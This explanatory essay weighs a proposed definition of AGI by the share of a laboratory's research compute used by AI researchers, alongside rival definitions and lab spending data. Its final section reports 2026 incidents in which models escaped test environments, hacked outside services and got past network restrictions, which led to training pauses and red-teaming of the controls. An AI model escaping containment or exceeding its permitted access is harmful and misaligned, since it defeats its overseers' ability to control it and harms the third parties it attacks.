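# Defining AGI by who does the research: the compute-share test and its rivals

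## How AGI has been defined, and how a laboratory uses its compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, unlike a program that only plays chess or recognises faces. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some people in AI felt the field had narrowed to machines that master a single task and wanted a name for its older, broader ambition. Several of the biggest AI companies now say their goal is AGI, but they disagree on what it is, as do the people who study it.

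Under one proposed definition, the compute-share test, a laboratory has AGI once its AI researchers (AI systems that do research work) use more of its research compute than its human researchers do. Research compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to develop AI rather than to serve customers. To judge this test, a reader needs to know the rival definitions and how a laboratory ordinarily uses its computing power.

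### Definitions by ability, by economic effect and by research

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives the common version in its short briefing *AGI*, which is a system at least as capable as a human at "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". For its own work, METR uses a much stricter definition, under which AI must do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months. A system could match an ordinary person on nearly every hour-long task and still fail in the third week of a project.

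In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with five levels: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. They graded each system on what it does, regardless of how it does it. They rated the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time as Emerging, meaning about equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better, on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

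OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is still a definition by ability, since a system could qualify without ever being used, but the charter selects the relevant abilities by what people will pay for. Other economic definitions don't refer to ability at all. METR lists two such thresholds from press reports. One is $100 billion in profits, which TechCrunch described as a financial definition held by Microsoft and OpenAI. The other is 10% economic growth, which comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

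Some definitions of AGI depend on who does a laboratory's research. OpenAI (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction and carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. These are milestones in automating research and are separate from the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The compute-share definition uses a milestone of this kind to define AGI.

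METR also mentions the automation of AI research, but as something that systems short of AGI might achieve and that might then bring AGI sooner. It therefore treats automated research as a possible cause of AGI, whereas anyone who defines AGI by research labour treats it as AGI itself.

### Why people want a definition they can check

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked people in the field for their views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks present systems do not qualify, since a truly intelligent one would not need to train on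 the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who championed the term early on, has been using Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. The three disagree mostly about what the term means, so no test result would settle the matter between them.

In the charter, "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and the humans could be average workers or the best in each trade. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2024 that the two of them would probably not agree on even the year AGI arrived. Morris called the DeepMind ladder "a very practical, empirical definition", and it is more careful than most. But Scientific American points out that she and her colleagues did not specify which tasks to test, how many of them make a system general, or what level of human skill to compare against.

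The meaning has also changed over the decades. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

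The definition of AGI matters outside research because some governments now refer to AGI in their strategies and policies. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation that fits all the definitions is "simply impossible". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the lack of a clear definition also harms science, because the familiar word creates an illusion of consensus and underspecified goals lead to claims nobody can refute.

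An operational definition fixes a term by a procedure for observing or measuring whether it applies. If a doctor defines fever as a body temperature above 38 degrees Celsius, for example, two nurses with accurate thermometers will agree about who has one and can record when it started. Similarly, with an operational definition of AGI, people who disagree about the nature of intelligence could still agree on whether a system qualified, and a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2028 could be shown to be wrong.

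The risk is that people treat the procedure as the thing it was meant to measure. A patient can be gravely ill with a normal temperature. An auditor could check the $100 billion profit threshold, but a company might earn that money from advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot, while a laboratory with a far better system kept it in-house and earned nothing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the general problem one of external validity, which is whether a measurement corresponds to the real-world phenomenon it is supposed to capture. They doubt that AI benchmarks have enough external validity. These fixed sets of scored tasks are the most familiar attempt to make AGI measurable. They think that even a benchmark designed to broaden research ends up as another target for laboratories chasing top scores.

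An operational definition therefore answers one of their complaints but is open to another. They propose giving up AGI as a single goal and pursuing several specific ones instead. Anyone who wants to keep the term needs a procedure that outsiders can carry out and that still captures what made AGI worth discussing. The compute-share definition attempts this, and whether it succeeds depends a good deal on what "using compute" means inside a laboratory.

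### What a laboratory does with its compute

"Compute" means computing power, which in practice comes from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable current models, use it in four main ways.

An AI laboratory uses some of its compute to serve customers. Each time someone asks a chatbot a question, chips run the finished model to produce the answer, a process called inference. The laboratory also uses compute for final training runs, the long computations that produce the models it releases. Before those runs, it conducts experiments, which include testing ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that are never released. The newest use is running AI agents for the laboratory's own staff. These agents write code and launch and monitor training runs.

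Research compute covers all of these uses except serving customers. Running compute is the compute used to run AI systems that do research, while experiment compute is the compute used by experiments, whether a person or an AI launched them. If an agent spends an hour writing the code for a trial and then runs the trial overnight on 500 chips, the writing counts as running compute and the trial, which uses far more compute, counts as experiment compute.

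An observer also cannot tell these uses apart by looking at what the chips are doing, because serving customers, generating artificial data and much of reinforcement learning all involve running a model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

### Published estimates of the split

The most detailed public estimate of how a laboratory divides its compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "research compute". The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates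 training from research, Epoch combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. This window is one quarter later than the spending period because models come out some time after they are trained. The estimate was about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion R&D total, but it is very uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the main item, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run cost about $130 million if every input is at its low end and about $1.2 billion if every input is at its high end. Even the higher figure leaves most of the R&D total for other things. On the central numbers, roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending that year went to serving customers,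 7% to final training runs and two-thirds to experiments and other development work.

Other weaknesses come from the documents. They date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and they presumably exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Figures from one company in one year may not be typical. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, after both had disclosed their R&D compute spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Final runs seem to take a minority of R&D compute spending, though the evidence covers only three companies and has wide error bars. Denain and Wu also warn that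 they measured dollars, not operations. Chips often sit idle during experiments while jobs fail or wait their turn, whereas a final run keeps them busy, so experiments would account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. A definition of AGI based on a share of compute therefore has to specify the unit, such as dollars or operations.

Newer figures divide spending only into development and serving. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 split at even. It also has a 2025 estimate for Anthropic, which it calls "somewhat speculative" because it relies on press reports of the company's projections. Anthropic provided better evidence on 26 October 2026, when it filed the registration statement that a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s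 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) both put the company's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 at about $8.95 billion.

| Laboratory and period | Developing AI | Serving customers | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Epoch AI, from press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | roughly half | roughly half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
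| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Epoch AI, from press reports of projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion (66%) | $2.4 billion (27%), plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | Tom's Hardware, from the company's filing |

None of these estimates separates running compute from experiment compute. The $5.9 billion for Anthropic is what remained after Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving paying and free users. It combines training, research and the company's own use of its model Claude, so the cost of running an AI researcher is included but not listed separately.

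OpenAI has published the closest thing to a figure for running compute, but it is a price rather than a share. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) values the median human researcher's use of coding agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day. At the start of the year, the median human researcher had used agents only modestly. The growth rate in the title of Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* comes from a fit to the recent trend. But OpenAI calculated these values at the list prices it charges outside developers, which include a profit. Anthropic's serving costs were about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's margins are similar, which is a guess from another company's accounts, $2,400 of agent use would require about $360 of compute.

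### Why research compute is scarce

Compute can be scarce even at companies that have a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, all with wide margins of error. One million H100s could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

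Demand has grown faster. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion over the year and that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet full demand. By May the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Spending more does not quickly relieve the shortage. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit when it needs extra at short notice. In any given month, a laboratory therefore has a roughly fixed number of chips and can give more of them to one use only by taking them from another.

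Serving customers is the most obvious competing use for research compute. Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026 it took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers, yet it put about two-thirds of its compute into development and internal use. The revenue figure is an average, and the next dollar spent on serving might have earned less. Even so, Anthropic gives up sales to do research, in addition to paying for the chips. It does not disclose how it decides the split.

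The remaining compute for research is divided among final training runs, experiments and agents, and among teams that each want more. In September, OpenAI cautioned that the supply of compute, as well as the skill of its agents, may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI has also asked its human researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

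## The compute-share definition and the argument for it

The compute-share definition turns the comparison between AI researchers and human researchers into a fraction:

share = compute used by AI researchers / (compute used by AI researchers + compute used by human researchers)

The threshold is a compute share of one half. A laboratory where AI researchers use 30 units of compute and people use 70 has a share of 30% and does not have AGI. If AI researchers used 51 units and people used 49, it would. The definition applies to a laboratory together with the AI systems it uses, because a model that nobody uses for research has no share to calculate.

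### An informal proposal and its published relatives

The definition is an informal proposal with no known author. Searches for several wordings of it in papers, news reports, interviews and posts found related ideas but not the original source, though they could easily have missed a remark in a talk or podcast.

Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher in London, wrote in 2023 that he increasingly expected people to build a machine they agree is AGI before they agree on how to define it. In Dialectic's *AI's Reluctant Believer*, which draws lessons from a podcast interview with him, he calls the search for a definition "possibly hopeless". Wang does not propose the compute share, but his prediction helps explain its appeal. If people can recognise a good AI researcher without being able to say in general what makes it intelligent, their opinion of it should still show in how much they let it do.

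The published work closest to the compute-share definition is about measuring automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI has automated its own development. One is "compute distribution", how a company divides its use of compute. Another is the capital share of research spending, roughly the part that pays for equipment rather than people. The paper treats these as signs of automation and sets no level at which a laboratory would have AGI. It recommends using several metrics at once because none of them tracks automation perfectly. The compute-share definition sets a threshold on a single metric, so it risks giving the wrong answer when that metric fails to track automation.

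### What it means to use compute

The words "used by" in the formula have several possible meanings, and the result depends heavily on which one an auditor picks. Take an invented laboratory with 100 units of research compute, divided as follows:

- 20 units for a final training run
- 55 units for experiments that people launched
- 15 units for experiments that AI researchers launched
- 10 units for running those AI researchers

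The calculation excludes the final training run because the whole company plans it, so neither group can claim it. The other 80 units can produce four different shares.

| What the auditor counts | AI researchers | Human researchers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI running compute against human experiments | 10 | 55 | 10/65 = 15% |
| Experiments alone | 15 | 55 | 15/70 = 21% |
| Running compute and experiments together | 25 | 55 | 25/80 = 31% |
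| The same, with 40 of the 55 units credited to agents | 65 | 15 | 65/80 = 81% |

The 15% figure depends on a narrow meaning of "compute" that some economists use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, presents a theoretical model in which human researchers and AI systems divide up research tasks, some of which only people can do. It counts only the inference compute that runs the automated researchers, and leaves the other roles of compute in research to later work. That is reasonable in a model of who does the thinking, but it gives an odd comparison when treated as a share of a laboratory's compute. People think without using chips, so the 10 units used for the AI researchers' thinking are being compared with the 55 units used for people's experiments.

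Counting only the compute used for experiments compares like with like and gives 21%. But AI researchers also use compute to run, so a laboratory measuring how much of its compute they use would include both. This gives 31%, the figure closest to the literal wording of the definition.

The jump to 81% comes from a change in who gets credit. Suppose agents wrote the code and submitted the jobs for 40 of the 55 units of human experiments, each time at a person's request. If the auditor credits each experiment to whoever submitted it, those 40 units count toward the AI share. The laboratory then passes the threshold for AGI, although its systems are no more capable and every chip is doing the same work as before.

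Who counts as having used the 40 units depends on what the people asked for. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, imagines a brilliant human researcher with many automated junior researchers, who run countless variations on his idea. Most people would say that he is using the compute, just as a professor uses a laboratory where students do the pipetting. Wang's view of research also favours the human. He thinks that, at a high enough level, research consists of choosing an evaluation and then optimising numbers, so whoever chose what to measure did the important part.

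Suppose a person asks an AI agent to "find out why training became unstable" and reads its summary the next morning. Overnight, the agent thought of six explanations, ran thirty experiments and dropped the explanations that failed. The person set the goal, and the agent decided how to spend the compute. Chan and colleagues describe automation as a matter of degree, from using AI to suggest hypotheses up to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole process. Many requests in a laboratory will fall between those ends.

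A sensible rule would credit each experiment to whoever decided it was worth running. The 40 units would then stay with the people if they had specified the experiments, and move to the agents if the people had given only a goal. This rule is harder to apply than one based on who submitted the job, because someone has to record who made each decision. But it fits the definition's purpose, which is to find out whose judgement the laboratory relies on.

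An auditor would also need to choose the period over which to measure the compute share. If the period were short, a small laboratory might meet the definition of AGI for only a few days because an AI researcher had launched one very large experiment. Averaging over a quarter or a year would avoid this but delay the answer.

### Why the line is at one half

A majority is easy to understand, but there is also a better reason to put the line at one half. Suppose a laboratory divides E units of experiment compute between its AI researchers and its human researchers. Suppose also that each group's progress grows with the square root of the compute it gets, so that four times as much compute produces twice as much progress. Let a stand for the productivity of the AI researchers as a group, and h for that of the human researchers. If the AI researchers get x units, the laboratory's total progress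 is

a√x + h√(E − x)

To make this as large as possible, the laboratory should keep moving compute to the group that would gain more from the next unit, and stop when the next unit would add the same amount in either place. This happens when

x / (E − x) = (a / h)²

If the two groups are equally productive, each gets half of the compute. If the AI researchers are half as productive as the people, they get one unit of compute for every four the people get, a share of 20%. In the invented laboratory, where the AI researchers' experiments get 15 units and the people's get 55, the AI researchers would be about 52% as productive as the people.

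The square root is only an example. A different rate of diminishing returns would change the other shares, but an even split would still mean equal productivity if both groups face the same diminishing returns. One half is therefore the natural threshold if the aim is to find when AI researchers, as a group, turn compute into progress as well as people do. Individual AI researchers could still be worse than human ones, because a huge number of mediocre researchers could match a small staff of good ones.

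*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar threshold but measures research effort instead of compute. It starts from when AI research effort is on a par with human effort, and estimates how fast AI effort would grow over the following decade. AI effort multiplies by 5 each year in the conservative scenario and by 25 in the aggressive one, while the number of human researchers grows by 4% a year. Starting from an even split, AI would supply about 83% of the effort after one year in the conservative scenario and 96% in the aggressive one.

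If growth were nearly that fast, the exact threshold would hardly matter. At the slower rate, AI's share of the effort would rise from 40% to 60% in about six months. The share of compute could change much more slowly, however, because in the conservative scenario inference compute only doubles each year, and the rest of the growth in effort comes from other improvements, such as greater efficiency.

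### The argument from allocation

The argument for the definition relies on the economic idea of revealed preference, that people's choices are better evidence of what they value than their statements are. Research compute is scarce, the argument goes, so a laboratory that competes with others will give it to whoever uses it best, and its allocation shows whom it trusts to do research. The argument also holds that research is so demanding that a system must have something close to general ability to earn this trust. If these premises are right, a laboratory that gives most of its research compute to AI systems that do research has AGI.

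Scarcity matters because a laboratory with compute to spare could let every agent run any experiment, and a high share of compute going to agents would then be no sign that their research was good. Compute is expensive and in short supply, but the argument also requires that the shortage hold back research. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named compute for large experiments as a potential bottleneck, along with collecting real-world data and the time that experiments take to run. Where data or time is the limit, using extra compute takes little away from other research, so a laboratory's allocation of compute is weaker evidence of what it thinks of the agents' research.

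A reader's comment on ChinaTalk describes the shortage in more detail, though it is weak evidence because nobody has checked it. According to the commenter, each research team at a top laboratory gets a compute budget in advance and always queues enough experiments to use all of it, so a new researcher adds to progress only if their ideas are better than the average researcher's. That overstates the requirement a little, since a new idea only has to beat the weakest experiment the team would otherwise run. But it explains why the compute share could be a demanding test. In a laboratory with a full queue, competence alone wouldn't get an AI researcher any compute, because its experiment would have to displace someone else's.

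The claim that laboratories give compute to whoever uses it best rests mostly on incentives. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that if artificial researchers became as capable as human ones, a laboratory could add more of them quickly by giving them more compute, whereas training a human researcher takes years and costs a lot. The paper assumes that effective compute, which combines growth in hardware with improvements in how well software uses it, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little over a year, though somewhat fewer for the same cost, because some of the growth comes from extra spending on hardware. A laboratory that didn't use this opportunity would fall behind one that did.

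People inside laboratories don't always allocate compute this way. Hyperdimensional describes a human researcher who spends months refining an idea, winning over colleagues and persuading management to give it compute. The essay predicts that bureaucracy and internal politics will continue to decide how compute is divided between research directions as long as compute is a binding constraint. If that is right, a team can keep its budget because its leader argues well, even when an AI researcher has a better idea but nobody to argue for it. Budgets set in advance would slow reallocation further. Competition may correct such mistakes over a year or two, but probably not within a month.

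This objection matters less for a high share than for a low one. The people who allocate the compute are mostly human researchers and their managers, who have their own projects and careers. If they gave most of the compute to AI researchers anyway, they would be acting against their own interest, and outsiders would have good reason to take their judgement seriously. A share of 20% is harder to interpret, since it could reflect weak AI researchers or people who are slow to give up their budgets. This reasoning holds only if nobody is trying to produce a high share for its own sake, and a laboratory eager to announce AGI might be.

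Making a claim about AI researchers commits a lab to much less than giving them compute does. In July 2026, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* reported that OpenAI's Noam Brown rated the model above most human interns. He may well be right, but a lab can think highly of its interns and still give them little compute. When OpenAI asked its human researchers how much compute they would trade to keep their coding agents, it at least measured the agents' value in compute. But the question was hypothetical, and it concerned the agents' value as help for people, who would still decide how to use the compute they kept.

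Laboratories show how much they value human researchers by what they pay them. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and Hyperdimensional puts packages for top staff in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI system that does research has no salary, but a laboratory can give it compute. If the laboratory lets the system choose which experiments to run with that compute, the laboratory is betting that those experiments will be worth more than the ones it gave up.

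For that reason, the argument supports counting experiments more strongly than counting running compute. The compute that runs an AI researcher is closer to a wage, and a laboratory may spend a lot on wages for routine work. In the invented laboratory, the 15 units of experiments measure trust in the AI researchers better than the 10 units that run them, and the 15 should rise if that trust grows.

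A sceptic is most likely to reject the last step, from research ability to general ability, but it has some initial plausibility. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Somebody who does all this well has to write software, judge evidence and notice when a result looks wrong, often over months.

### What the definition has going for it

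Benchmark questions leak into training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. A laboratory can also train on similar tasks without having the questions themselves. The compute-share definition replaces the test set with whatever the laboratory needs to find out next, and since nobody knows the results yet, there are no answers to memorise. A laboratory can still raise its share artificially, but under fixed accounting rules it has to move real compute from people to AI researchers. Changing the rules is easier, as the jump from 31% to 81% shows, so the rules would have to be settled before anyone started measuring.

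The compute-share test also has higher stakes than a benchmark, where a mistaken score is merely embarrassing, because a laboratory can't recover compute it spends on bad experiments. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, moving 1% of its development compute to worse researchers would have put about $59 million at risk in six months, which is more than is at stake in one point on most other tests of AI ability.

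Because the share is a continuous number, it can be useful even to people who reject the line at one half. Someone who thinks nothing special happens at 50% could still learn from a rise from 12% to 31% in a year, and could forecast the next year's figure. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI marks no sudden change in what AI systems are like or in how they affect the world. That view is compatible with a gradually rising share, but not with calling the moment the share passes one half "AGI".

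The same essay contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. An explosion made the Manhattan Project's success unmistakable, but according to the essay, AGI is unobservable and could be identified only in retrospect. Little has happened since to contradict this. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out, neither named a definition, test or standard of evidence, so nobody could check whether they were right.

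A laboratory could log its compute share by recording which jobs ran on its chips, for how long, and who decided to run them. Chan and colleagues think companies could track compute distribution relatively easily, and more easily than the time researchers spend on different tasks. They suggest that companies could report it confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals, and think outside groups could begin estimating it from public sources. Their metric is broader than the share in the definition, which also requires a record of whether a person or an AI researcher chose each experiment. With that record, a laboratory could identify the day its share passed one half. Knowing that date would not resolve the main complaint in *AGI is not a milestone*, which is that declaring AGI has no consequences for businesses, policymakers or safety, whatever definition is used.

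## Cases in which compute share and research ability come apart

Under the compute-share definition, a laboratory has AGI if and only if AI systems doing research use more than half of its compute. A share above one half is therefore both sufficient and necessary for AGI. One convincing counterexample would defeat either claim, though a defender can sometimes rescue the claim by changing what the auditor counts.

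### High shares without able AI researchers

The clearest counterexample to sufficiency comes from *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016). Until then, experts had mostly designed a neural network's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) by hand. Zoph and Le, who worked at Google Brain, trained a small neural network called the controller to design other networks.

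For each layer, the controller chose the number of filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across an image, from 24, 36, 48 or 64. It also chose their height and width, each from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels. The system then built the resulting network, trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and tested it on 5,000 pictures held back from training. It used the accuracy as a reward, so that the controller became more likely to make choices that had worked. The search trained 800 networks at once on 800 GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work, and tried 12,800 architectures in all.

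After some further tuning, the best network misclassified 3.65% of the test pictures. That was slightly better than the previous best network of a similar kind, although another human design in the paper's comparison had reached 3.46%. Later accounts differ on how long the search took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, while an earlier survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), gives three to four. The search would therefore have used between about 270,000 and 540,000 GPU-hours.

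The controller had two layers of 35 units each, so almost all of this compute must have gone to the networks it proposed. The controller couldn't read a paper, question the dataset or decide that another problem mattered more. Zoph and Le chose the images, the options for each layer, the scoring method and the schedule on which the networks got deeper. Those options allowed 64 combinations per layer, or about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, but every network was a candidate solution to the one problem that people had chosen.

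Suppose a small laboratory in 2017 had given 60% of its research compute to a search like this and the rest to its human researchers. Its compute share would have been 60%, but nobody would have said it had AGI.

A random number generator could have achieved the same compute share. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), which used a different set of possible designs, compared a learned controller with random choice at equal compute. The controller's best network was just over one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10, a real advantage on this test, and the paper concludes that the learned search was better. But random choice did nearly as well, so much of the success must have come from the set of possible designs and the number of networks tried.

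A defender can reply that the controller was not an AI researcher, so its compute should not count. This is reasonable, but the auditor then needs a test for being an AI researcher before calculating any share. If the test is demanding, it becomes the real definition of AGI and the share adds little. A modest test could admit only systems that can take part in every stage of research that Chan and colleagues list, from generating ideas to analysing results. The controller would fail, because all it could do with a result was use one accuracy figure to adjust its next choices. Present-day agents built on language models would pass, including many that are bad at research.

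Bad agents are a harder problem for the definition. At each of two hypothetical laboratories, AI researchers settle five questions a month and people use 30 units of compute. The agents at one laboratory run a small trial first and use 2 units per question, for a total of 10 units and a 25% share. The agents at the other skip the trial, launch jobs with bugs in them and use 8 units per question, for a total of 40 units and a 57% share. Both laboratories learn the same things, but only the one with the worse agents has AGI under the definition.

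Architecture search is a similar case. After 2016, other groups quickly found methods that needed less compute. One was weight sharing, in which candidate networks reuse what earlier ones have learned instead of each training from scratch. A laboratory that adopted these methods and gave the saved compute to human researchers would have seen automated search's share of its compute fall as the search improved.

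A competitive laboratory would probably notice the waste eventually and take the compute away, as the argument from allocation implies. But research experiments often fail for good reasons, and a manager may need weeks to tell whether a run failed because of a bad idea or a bad agent.

A laboratory that trusts its agents less, and so monitors them more, can also raise its compute share. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. An auditor might count that as part of the compute used to run AI researchers. In the invented laboratory with 100 units, adding 2 units of monitoring to the 10 units of running compute would raise the share from 31% to 33%. The increase is small, but it would move the laboratory closer to AGI under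 the compute-share test without making its agents better at research.

### Delegation and dismissal

A capable agent can also use a lot of compute without making any research decisions. Suppose a human researcher wants to know how a model's accuracy depends on two training settings. She picks 20 values of each and tells an agent to run all 400 combinations. The agent submits the jobs, restarts the ones that crash and draws the chart. This takes skill, but the agent would have run the same experiments even if it didn't know what they were for.

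Unlike the other agent, the one that spent a night finding out why training had become unstable chose its own experiments. But an auditor looking only at the job logs would credit both agents with all the compute they used.

The difference is discretion, meaning how much the agent was free to decide. An agent may be free to choose an experiment's settings, the experiment itself, the question, or whether to hand the compute back because nothing is worth running. Zoph and Le's controller chose only settings, but it chose them for all 12,800 of its networks, so a rule that credits each experiment to whoever picked it would credit the controller with the whole search. To exclude the controller for lack of discretion, a defender has to require freedom to choose the experiment or the question.

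A laboratory can also raise its share without changing its agents. If the company with 100 units dismissed three-fifths of its human researchers and used their chips to serve customers, the human researchers' compute would drop from 55 units to 22. The AI researchers would still use 25, so the share would rise from 31% to 53%. Mass resignations would have the same effect.

Dismissing human researchers is sometimes good evidence of AI research ability. A laboratory that replaces people with AI researchers and gives them the people's compute is relying on them for its research, whereas one that sells the compute is just doing less research. The best fix is to publish the total amounts of compute alongside the share, so that anyone could see whether the AI researchers' compute had grown or only the people's had shrunk.

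### Low shares despite able AI researchers

The claim that a high share is necessary faces different problems, because AI systems could be good at research and still have a low share. A good AI researcher may predict that an experiment will fail and not run it. Able AI researchers may also cost too much to run. If an agent needs $6,000 of compute to do a day's work that a person does for $4,000, the laboratory will keep the person, and she will continue to run the experiments. Or a law might require a named person to choose every large training run, which would keep the share low however good the agents became.

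Safety concerns can lead a lab to restrict its models' use of compute even when their research ability hasn't changed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, along with four other services. OpenAI at first stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and other research continued, but OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training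 of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

OpenAI's next pause is a better test case because it covered more of what AI researchers do. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its report, which is quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. An AI researcher works through inference with tool use, since it has to write code, launch jobs and read the results.

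The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime, it had tightened its controls and set teams of AI agents to look for ways to escape them. The agents found several, including a previously unknown security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

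The pause did not make OpenAI's existing models worse at research. Its effect on the company's compute share is harder to work out because OpenAI has not published that figure. In a hypothetical laboratory, AI researchers might normally use 52 units of compute a day and people 48. If a pause stopped all of the AI researchers' work and none of the people's, the AI share would fall from 52% to zero for 11 days and then return to 52%. By the compute-share test, the laboratory would lose AGI and then regain it without any change in its models.

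Measuring over a longer period helps only laboratories well above the threshold. Over a 92-day quarter, the pause would lower the 52% laboratory's share to 49%, while a laboratory with a normal share of 60% would still have 57%.

A real pause would also stop some of the people's compute. OpenAI's pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, much of which people had presumably launched. Suppose the AI researchers in the invented laboratory switched to an older model and kept 30 of their 52 units, while people kept 20 of their 48. The AI researchers' share would rise from 52% to 60%. A pause lowers the share only if it stops a larger fraction of the AI researchers' compute than of the people's. That seems likely when the pause is aimed at agents with tools, but either way outsiders could learn nothing from the change about how good the agents were.

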